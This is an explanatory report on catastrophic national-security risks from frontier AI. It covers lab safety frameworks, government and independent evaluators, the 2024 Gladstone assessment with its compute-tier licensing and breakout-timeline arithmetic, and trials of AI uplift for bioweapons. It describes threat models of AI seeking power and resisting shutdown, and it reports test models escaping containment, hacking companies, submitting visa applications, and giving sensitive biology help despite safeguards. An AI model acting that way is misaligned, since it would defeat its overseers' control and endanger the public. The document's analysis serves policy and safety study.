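# Catastrophic national security risks from advanced AI and the safety warnings of laboratory employees

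## Frontier laboratories, the risks at issue and the bodies that assess them

Since about 2023, governments have treated the most advanced AI systems as a possible source of mass-casualty harm. Officials and outside researchers have tried to determine whether such a system could help someone build a biological weapon or disable a power grid, whether a foreign state could steal it, and whether it could escape its developers' control. Over the same period, employees of the companies that build these systems have warned, some by name and some anonymously, that their employers' safety and security work is inadequate for the danger. To judge the assessments or the warnings, a reader needs to know how a company makes a model and who gets to examine it before its public release.

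### Laboratories and the life of a model

A frontier laboratory is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) belong on any list, but sources differ on which other companies they include. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the US standards institute, names Microsoft and xAI alongside Google DeepMind. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists six companies that signed a White House safety accord in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker.

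Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that SB 53, a 2025 California law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The operation count is an easily checked proxy for capability, but a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall below the threshold.

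To make a model, a company first feeds a neural network enormous amounts of text, code and images, while a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it predicts the material well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In further rounds of training, engineers teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work as an agent, planning and carrying out many steps on a computer without a person prompting each one. Testing takes place during and after these rounds. The company's own staff may then use the model for weeks or months before its release, often to write the code for its successor. Usually the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so that it can monitor customers' use and cut them off. Some companies instead publish the weights, which they cannot recall afterwards.

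Much can go wrong before a model is released. Its weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends, and an agent with internet access can do damage during a test. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, mentions reports of models that broke out of containment in testing and hacked real companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case before a new federal task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In October 2026, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, including confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). A safety rule that applies only at release would come too late for all of these cases.

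### What counts as catastrophic

People use "catastrophic risk" for very different amounts of harm. The assessment that Gladstone AI, a small American company, wrote for the US State Department in 2024 covered events up to human extinction, and in a passage quoted by VentureBeat it likened the risks to weapons of mass destruction. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets a far lower threshold. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, set the casualty threshold at 100 people.

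The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that exclusions include risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already public.

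The world's population is more than a hundred million times California's threshold of 50 people, so a warning of catastrophic risk in California's sense is a much weaker claim than Gladstone's and much easier to support. Statutes can also differ on how likely the harm must be. New York's RAISE Act, as its sponsors first proposed it, required that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the narrower standard.

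There are three main routes by which an advanced model could lead to harm on this scale.

Weaponization is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause large-scale harm, for example by designing a pathogen or finding unknown flaws in the software that runs a water supply. The danger comes from the user's intent, since the model does what the user wants.

Theft occurs when a foreign state, a criminal group or an insider copies model weights or the research secrets behind them. The thief saves the cost of the training run and avoids the developer's filters and monitoring.

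Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop or correct it. Gladstone argues that this could happen without anyone intending harm, because a highly competent system with almost any goal would tend to find it useful to gain power and prevent its own shutdown.

Theft of model weights matters mostly because it increases the other two risks, weaponization and loss of control. Edouard Harris, one of Gladstone's founders, told VentureBeat that once a company releases a model's weights openly, someone else may fine-tune it for weaponization, and then "you can't take it back". Stolen weights can't be taken back either, and the developer may not know they are gone. A thief can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and no one at the original company will see what the new user asks of it. Loss of control also becomes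 more likely, because the thief may run the model with weaker containment than the developer used, and the developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machines. The Gladstone report says more generally that the spread of these capabilities "serves to amplify both risks".

Experts disagree about how seriously to take the most extreme risks, such as human extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction, told TVW that the median view among surveyed AI researchers is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He was paraphrasing an opinion survey aloud, so the figure is evidence that researchers are worried but hardly a measurement of the risk. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and fears centralized control of AI more.

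### Tests and safety frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Testers often want to know the model's "uplift", or how much it adds to what its user already knows. A recent example is DualChem, which the data company Scale AI built in partnership with the US government's testing center. It has 600 expert-written questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, chosen because they might be asked for either legitimate or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They also answered most of the questions they had flagged as possibly dual-use.

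The accuracy figure measures what a model knows, while the last finding concerns its safeguards. An evaluation has to assess the two separately, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and a thief could train the refusals away. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as ExecutiveGov reports. Neither kind of result shows whether a novice using the model could make a weapon in a real laboratory, which would require a trial with people.

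A good score shows that a model has the capability being tested, but a poor score is harder to interpret because the testers may have prompted the model badly or run out of time. With agents, testers can also miss serious mistakes made along the way if they check only the final result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight.

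A safety framework is a company's published policy stating which capability levels require which safeguards. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. If tests show that a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company should have certain protections in place before it deploys the model. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to send the state summaries of certain catastrophic-risk assessments, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. But the company still writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one, and it can rewrite the policy.

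### Who assesses the models

The main civilian assessment body in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Documents from that year therefore use both names. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) explains that the new name reflects a September 29 executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Voluntary agreements with the companies allow it to test models before and after release, and ExecutiveGov counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

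The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the center had an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, lacked a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, though others think that being closer to the president could bring it money and standing.

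Intelligence agencies have gained a larger role in assessing frontier models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified set of tests and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no license or permit. Its tests concern cyber capabilities, so they would not cover a model whose only dangerous capabilities were biological.

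The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside check for errors. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary scheme would have a gap if a major developer declined to take part. It also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government can act outside the scheme. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not yet released the framework it had finalized in August, so outsiders could not examine the scheme's terms.

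The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that took up the visa case. It adopted its charter in October 2026, which started a 120-day period that ends in February 2027, and it plans a system for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents. Stan, citing a White House account, reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

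Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models and advises ministers, but it too depends on the companies' consent. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but did not order them to accept it. The institute has more money than its American counterpart, and the autumn 2026 Budget added another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry association techUK.

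The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs in having statutory backing. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Act's strictest duties for such models presumptively start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

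Outside government, a few independent evaluators work with the laboratories. METR, a nonprofit in California, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete, judged by the time a human would need. Apollo Research, based in London, studies whether models deceive the people who test or supervise them. Both need the companies' cooperation to see anything unreleased, and the companies can limit an evaluator's access or go without an evaluation, according to the Associated Press. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a laboratory with access to its staff, models and records, would see more. The companies that signed the White House accord have also agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, CNA reported.

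### Why employees matter as a source

Except for the AI Office, each of these bodies sees roughly what a company agrees to show it, and even the AI Office has to know what to ask for. The public sees even less. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements giving NIST access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for publishing test results. Outsiders can buy access to a released model and test it, but this will not reveal how staff are using the next model, which internal tests went badly, or how many people could steal the weights.

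Employees can know these things, and they can also tell whether a company followed its own framework or hurried a test to meet a launch date, which a published policy does not reveal. *AISN #63*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives the official reasoning that governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they handle catastrophic risk. It adds that the expert report behind SB 53 recommended whistleblower protection along with transparency and incident reporting. Whistleblower protection makes a company's disclosures more useful because employees can safely contradict them.

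Testimony from laboratory employees also has weaknesses. Many employees cannot publish the documents that would prove their claims, and readers have little means of checking who wrote an anonymous account. An engineer on one team may know little about the next team's work, and someone who resigns in alarm may correctly report a skipped test but wrongly predict a catastrophe. An employee's warning about something they handled directly, such as a test result or an access log, therefore deserves more weight than their forecast of how the technology will develop.

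## The 2024 assessment written for the US State Department

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a report on the risks of advanced AI. The bureau already dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and it wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. Gladstone AI, then a four-person company, won the contract, worth $250,000 according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Gladstone delivered the report on February 26, 2024, and it became public on March 11. The State Department did not answer TIME's question about what it had decided on monitoring AI.

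Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had previously run an AI company, wrote the assessment with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. The brothers had been briefing American officials since 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that another department was responsible for them.

The US government paid for the report, but the first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the government. Edouard Harris wrote in 2025 that the authors had met strong resistance behind the scenes to printing words like "extinction" and even "AGI", but he did not say who had resisted. The report uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can outperform humans in every economically and strategically relevant field.

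### What two hundred conversations can show

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) say in *Defense in Depth* that they developed the plan over thirteen months and spoke with more than 200 people. These included American, British and Canadian officials, staff of cloud companies and safety organizations, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the frontier laboratories. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that Gladstone had sought out every major group with an informed opinion, including skeptics of AI risk. At the laboratories, it spoke to executives, policy staff, and the safety and capabilities teams. Gladstone also held workshops where weapons experts from several US agencies tried to find faults in its analysis and recommendations.

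Interviews like these are a good way to learn what companies do not publish. If an engineer describes a risky test that nobody monitored, an investigator knows what to ask the company about. But Gladstone chose whom to interview and did not name the laboratory staff it quoted, so outsiders cannot repeat the interviews or tell how common such lapses were. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who agreed with most of Gladstone's picture, makes this criticism in *On the Gladstone Report*, noting that the passage about laboratories lacking countermeasures for loss of control relies on three people, who may have been the most worried of the 200. He wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their laboratory was unprepared.

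No number of interviews could measure the probability of a catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz, the assessment concedes that there is no direct evidence either way about loss of control and that one has to rely on theoretical arguments.

The references in the executive summary vary in strength too. The authors support the claim that AI creates risks comparable to weapons of mass destruction with their own 2023 survey of the field, a mathematical paper on power-seeking, Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive and a tweet about malware. They cite only that survey for the claim that someone could steal models from American laboratories and use them against the United States.

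### From competition to catastrophe

The report's causal argument begins with competition. The leading laboratories have all said they intend or expect to build AGI, and Gladstone thought the first to succeed would get most of the economic rewards. A laboratory that slows down to be careful therefore risks losing those rewards to a faster competitor.

The next step in the argument is that laboratories underinvest in safety and security. More computing power soon gives a company a better product to sell, while tighter control over who can copy the weights earns it nothing. In a passage quoted by TIME, Gladstone says that laboratories have no immediate incentive to pay for safety or security measures that bring no direct economic return, though some do so "out of genuine concern". Much of the harm from an accident or a theft would also fall on people outside the company. According to Mowshowitz,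 the report also says that the law offered no way to hold the creator of an open model liable when someone else used it to do harm.

Underinvestment then makes theft, weaponization and loss of control more likely. Poor security makes a model easier to steal, and customers can misuse it more easily when monitoring is poor. A laboratory that spends too little on alignment, the research on making systems act as their developers intend, may build a system it cannot control.

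Gladstone argued that the government should act early because AI was advancing faster than the ordinary policy process and some of the damage would be permanent, since nobody can recall weights or chips that have already spread. So Harris and colleagues want a wide margin of safety, with several overlapping controls in case one fails. Engineers call this defense in depth, which gave the report its title.

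The evidence is strongest for the first step, because the laboratories announced their ambitions publicly. Underinvestment is harder to establish. Competition can also encourage security, since a laboratory whose weights are stolen loses its lead. The argument therefore also depends on theft harming the laboratory much less than everyone else, which is plausible for a model that could help build a weapon but not for a weaker one.

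Mowshowitz noted in 2024 that there were no public reports of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights, and he suspected that nobody had yet seriously tried. He also thought the assessment understated the risk of losing control of AI because it considered only failures of alignment. In his view, competition could lead people to hand power to AI systems deliberately, even if the systems worked as intended.

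### Five lines of effort

Gladstone grouped its proposals into five "lines of effort", with quick measures meant to buy time for slower ones.

The assessment's plan began with interim safeguards for the next one to three years. The executive branch would set up an AI observatory to follow developments at the frontier, require developers to adopt provisional safeguards, create a task force to oversee them, and control exports along the AI supply chain. The assessment named four existing laws, including the Defense Production Act, that might give the president the necessary authority, but warned that they might not apply. In that case, the government would ask the laboratories to adopt safeguards voluntarily. Mowshowitz doubted that the companies would agree to a voluntary pause without much stronger evidence that one was needed.

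To prepare, the government would form interagency working groups, train officials and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. It would also list warning signs, as intelligence agencies do for military attacks. The contingency plans determine how much advance notice the government needs, and the breakout timeline depends on that.

The third line of effort was research. Gladstone wanted the federal government to fund alignment and security work and safety standards that regulators could later apply. Some of this research could use public models, but some would need access to the companies' unreleased systems, and some would have to be classified.

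Congress would replace the interim rules with permanent legislation on a timeline of four years or more. The legislation would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to license the development and deployment of advanced models, and would make developers liable under civil and criminal law.

Finally, the United States would try to extend these rules abroad through a treaty. An International AI Agency would check compliance, and the US and its allies would jointly control the supply of advanced chips. The authors envisaged reporting by cloud providers and tracking built into hardware, but no deeper monitoring, because they feared other countries would build their own supply chains to avoid it. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why China would join or what would happen if it stayed out. The authors listed reliable verification among the unsolved problems.

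### Compute tiers and licensing rules

The proposed agency would sort models mainly by the number of computing operations used to train them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) gives the usual reasons for this measure. Regulators can estimate it before training and verify it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts small companies and academic researchers because large training runs cost millions of dollars.

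In Mowshowitz's example, Tier 2 begins at 10²³ operations, Tier 3 at 10²⁴ and Tier 4 at 10²⁵. A Tier 2 developer would also have to test the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, and a score of 70% would move the model up to Tier 3. The authors regarded a leak of a Tier 3 model's weights as irreversible and a possible threat to national security, so Mowshowitz presumed that developers could not publish weights at that level. The authors considered Tier 4 models too dangerous to develop for now. By comparison, the EU's AI Act merely adds duties at 10²⁵ operations.

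The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would place it inside the forbidden tier. TIME, however, reported that the example cap could be just above the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Both accounts can be right only if Gladstone used a lower estimate of GPT-4's training computation.

Edouard Harris replied in the comments under Mowshowitz's essay that every number illustrated how to calculate consistent thresholds and none was a recommendation. He said the field was moving too fast for any fixed figure to stay current for long. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but expected readers to treat the numbers as proposals anyway, as many had.

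Developers would have a duty of care under civil law that included securing their weights and preventing their systems from breaking into other people's computers. A company with a smaller model could opt into Tier 3, accepting stricter rules in exchange for protection from strict liability, which would make it pay for harm even if it had not been negligent. The most serious violations would be felonies. In an emergency, the agency could suspend a license, order a company to disable a capability, or impose a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their economic losses if an emergency order later proved unjustified.

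Gladstone AI (2024) extended the idea in a guide for Congress that June. It proposed licenses for hardware and data-center providers as well as model developers, along with protection for whistleblowers. It also wanted developers to demonstrate with high confidence that a model would be safe before they started building it. That would be a very demanding test, since the action plan expressed doubt that evaluations could rule out dangerous capabilities even in a finished model.

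### How a breakout timeline works

The licensing rules were meant to keep the breakout timeline long. The breakout timeline is the time an actor would need to train a model equal to a given reference model from scratch. Gladstone's example target was 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions, but Gladstone expected regulators to choose their own target based on how much notice contingency planners needed.

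The following arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from Gladstone's report. The basic formula is:

time = training operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the kind of arithmetic used in training. At 40% utilization it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 1,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁷. If training a GPT-4 equivalent takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it lasts 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which is close to Gladstone's 18-month target.

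A regulator would more likely start from the target timeline and solve the formula for the number of chips. For a timeline of 18 months, an actor without a license could have at most about 1,060 H100s. An actor with 10,000 would need only two months.

The result depends on progress in algorithms and hardware. The table includes a hypothetical training method that reaches the same performance with a third of the operations. It also includes a chip five times faster, the improvement that one commenter on Mowshowitz's essay attributed to Nvidia's next generation.

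| Case, with 1,000 chips | Operations needed | Useful operations per second | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 19 months |
| Algorithms three times as efficient | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 months |
| Chips five times as fast | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 months |
| Both improvements | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 39 days |

To restore the 18-month timeline after the algorithmic improvement alone, the regulator would have to cut the allowance from about 1,060 chips to about 350.

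A fixed limit on training operations also becomes less strict as training methods improve. Under a cap of 10²⁵ operations, nobody could legally train a GPT-4 equivalent with the original method, which needs twice that amount. The improved method needs only 6.7 × 10²⁴, so a developer could legally train an equally dangerous model. The cap would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to remain as strict as it was originally. Faster chips do not weaken the cap in this way, but they let a developer reach it sooner.

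In a passage quoted by TIME, Gladstone wrote that if algorithms keep improving, it could "ultimately become impractical" to control the spread of AI through computing power. Its plan would let the agency lower the computing threshold if it found dangerous capabilities in existing models and raise it if there was enough evidence of safety. LawAI, a legal research group, later argued that updating may be the most important element of an AI policy, because a law with a static threshold will soon miss its target by default. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, raises the same concern about regulations that define AI systems by the number of operations used to train them.

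But lowering a legal limit may be politically hard. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay thought that regulators would never lower one, so they would have to start with a limit that looked absurdly low. Another predicted that a cap would speed up the problem, because researchers would focus on getting more capability out of fewer operations.

The assessment also considers slowing algorithmic progress directly by restricting the publication of research that makes training more efficient. It concedes that this could harm the American AI industry and might not be feasible. Mowshowitz, who supported much of the plan, thought such restrictions went too far.

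The formula leaves out the time it takes to recruit engineers, collect data and recover from failed runs, so it is reasonable as a worst case but would overstate what most actors could do. It also assumes that the actor has to train a model. Someone who steals the weights of GPT-4, or downloads published weights of equal quality, has a breakout timeline of roughly zero, however few chips the regulator allows. Gladstone's limits on computing power would therefore have achieved little without its rules on security and open weights.

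### Objections and the authors' replies

Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the United States was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training runs above a threshold. The US government was then seeking more transparency about the largest runs, and he thought only an outside shock would change that approach. Mowshowitz answered that Allen would probably have said the same about reporting thresholds a year or two earlier. The Harris brothers recognized that many in the industry would find their recommendations overzealous. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that they had built the plan on trends they expected to last, such as scaling, and left some details to be settled when the government implemented it.

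On legislation, Allen's forecast has held up well. In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with laws on safety frameworks, while Congress was still considering its own measures.

Other critics feared that the proposed rules would harm American innovation. Gladstone replied that the rules would leave most AI companies untouched, and accepted that the few building dangerous systems would move more slowly. It added that better security would help the United States compete, because rivals gain from whatever they can steal. Mowshowitz found this convincing in principle but thought the example thresholds, which Gladstone had said it was not recommending, would gravely harm American competitiveness and drive development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He would have protected model weights only from 10²⁵ or, more realistically, 10²⁶ training operations,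 and banned nothing below 10²⁷. At those levels he expected little effect on innovation outside the most powerful future models.

The proposed restrictions on open weights were more contentious, since the report suggested that violations might carry jail time. Allen asked whether the open-source community would simply move to Europe. William Falcon, chief executive of the open-source platform Lightning AI, dismissed the danger as silly and said that closed AI was more likely to cause an extinction. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that he and his colleagues had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives. They favored restrictions because a user with the weights could cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Harris's explanation answers the complaint that they undervalued open source but not Allen's question, because an American ban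 would not bind developers in other countries.

A licensing regime could also concentrate power. Mowshowitz complained that the plan did not address what he considered the best arguments against regulation, that governments regulate badly and that large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage. He also pointed out that a ban starting below GPT-4 would either force existing models off the market or give them a permanent monopoly. The plan does warn against burdening small firms, and the right to sue would discourage careless use of the emergency powers. Neither protection would help a newcomer trying to compete at the frontier, since it would need a license from an agency that its established rivals might influence.

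Critics also attacked the evidence and the people who gathered it. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, endorsed a post that apparently mocked the survey as unscientific. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, noted that Edouard Harris had once described the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, as a deep and interesting question. His comment shows that he took the theory of loss of control seriously, but it is not evidence that he misreported an interview.

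Beall had left Gladstone to start a political action committee, Americans for AI Safety, which launched on the day the report came out, raising a practical question about independence. Jeremie Harris said that the committee was entirely independent of Gladstone, that Gladstone had played no part in the timing, and that the company had taken no outside funding. Gladstone has said its revenue comes mainly from government work. That protects it from pressure by AI companies, but Gladstone also sells AI training to government agencies, and the action plan recommends that the government spend heavily on educating its officials.

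Edouard Harris said in the June 2024 announcement that the authors had been somewhat skeptical of regulating frontier AI until laboratory insiders changed their minds. The interviews may have persuaded him and his brother that regulation was necessary, but they had already been worried about the technology for years. They gave up their previous company to study its risks after GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

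## What tests show about biological, chemical and cyber weapons

The Gladstone report relied on interviews and theory. Researchers have since measured some of the risks it describes by testing uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. If 10% of people finish a task with the internet alone and 15% finish it when they also have a model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Without the comparison, a tester might credit the model with knowledge that anyone could find in a textbook.

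Uplift is most useful as a measure for biological and chemical weapons, because a person still has to do physical work. A model can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, so testers usually measure what it completes without human help.

### Biology on a screen

Leading models now outscore most specialists on written questions. The nonprofit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test from 322 questions about why laboratory experiments fail and how to fix them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

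Novices also do much better on such questions when they have a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite safeguards.

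But the models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the virology test, assisted novices scored 28%, about half what the models scored alone. Novices may therefore get more out of the same model as they learn how to question it.

### The laboratory trial

A person who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomized controlled trial in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to stop dangerous requests, so participants could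 get more help than the public would.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents'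 forecasts, 27% with models and 12% without, were also far too high.

Some of the secondary results favored the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell narrowly short of statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

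Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit, or a lower chance of success. They estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

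The trial does not rule out uplift from the models. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

How much later models could help depends partly on why these models helped so little. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching and practicing, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If hands-on skill was the main obstacle, a more knowledgeable chatbot may not help much. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would also often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, also found frequent errors and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Developers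 can fix such errors by training a better model.

### Why the trial does not settle the matter for newer models

The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived partway through, in August 2025. All are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of frontier risk.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that newer AI agents can increasingly operate specialized biological design software themselves, so users no longer have to follow written instructions for it. GovAI thinks this lets more people use such tools and lets experts try far more designs than before. A trial of novices using 2025 chatbots could not have measured either effect.

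In other respects, the trial may have made the work look easier than it is. Participants did not have to build a laboratory or obtain materials, they did the tasks separately instead of completing a whole project, and the virus they produced was simple. A novice outside the trial would face these added difficulties, though perhaps with better AI.

Studies like this trial are rare because they are expensive and slow, according to a coauthor's post published by METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Until recently, they could use written tests to help rule out danger because models did worse than experts, but models now do better, so the tests can no longer serve that purpose. The coauthor proposes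 running a large trial roughly every six months and developing safeguards before any trial shows that they are urgent.

### The skeptics' case, and what it assumes

Olvera makes the skeptical case in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. She accepts that AI can help with research and planning, but argues that most of the remaining work is physical and that every stage has to succeed. If a plan has seven stages, each with a 50% chance of success, its overall chance of success is less than 1%. Making one or two stages easier would still leave it very likely to fail.

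The same multiplication could help the attacker if AI helped a little at every stage. Suppose it multiplied each of the seven chances by 1.42, the trial's estimate, raising them from 50% to 71%. The overall chance would rise from 0.8% to about 9%, nearly twelve times as high. The trial doesn't show that this happens, because the estimate is uncertain and applies to well-defined tasks in a supplied laboratory. Still, Olvera's argument depends on AI not helping with most of the stages. It also depends on the attacker being a novice, because she acknowledges that experts are much more likely to succeed at steps within their specialty.

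David Manheim, founder of a nonprofit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, offers a different reason for doubt in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He thinks terrorism is rare because most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give those few people the expertise they lack. Both could be right, because attacks can be very rare and still pose a serious risk if each could kill millions.

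Experts who have tested the chatbots tend to be more alarmed. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman describes a model that gave him steps he had not asked about. He thought the safeguards its maker later added were inadequate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Neither claim measures uplift. Relman could recognize good answers that a novice might not, and a model can still help a novice by assembling public information that would otherwise be hard to find.

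### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and the specialists needed to develop them.

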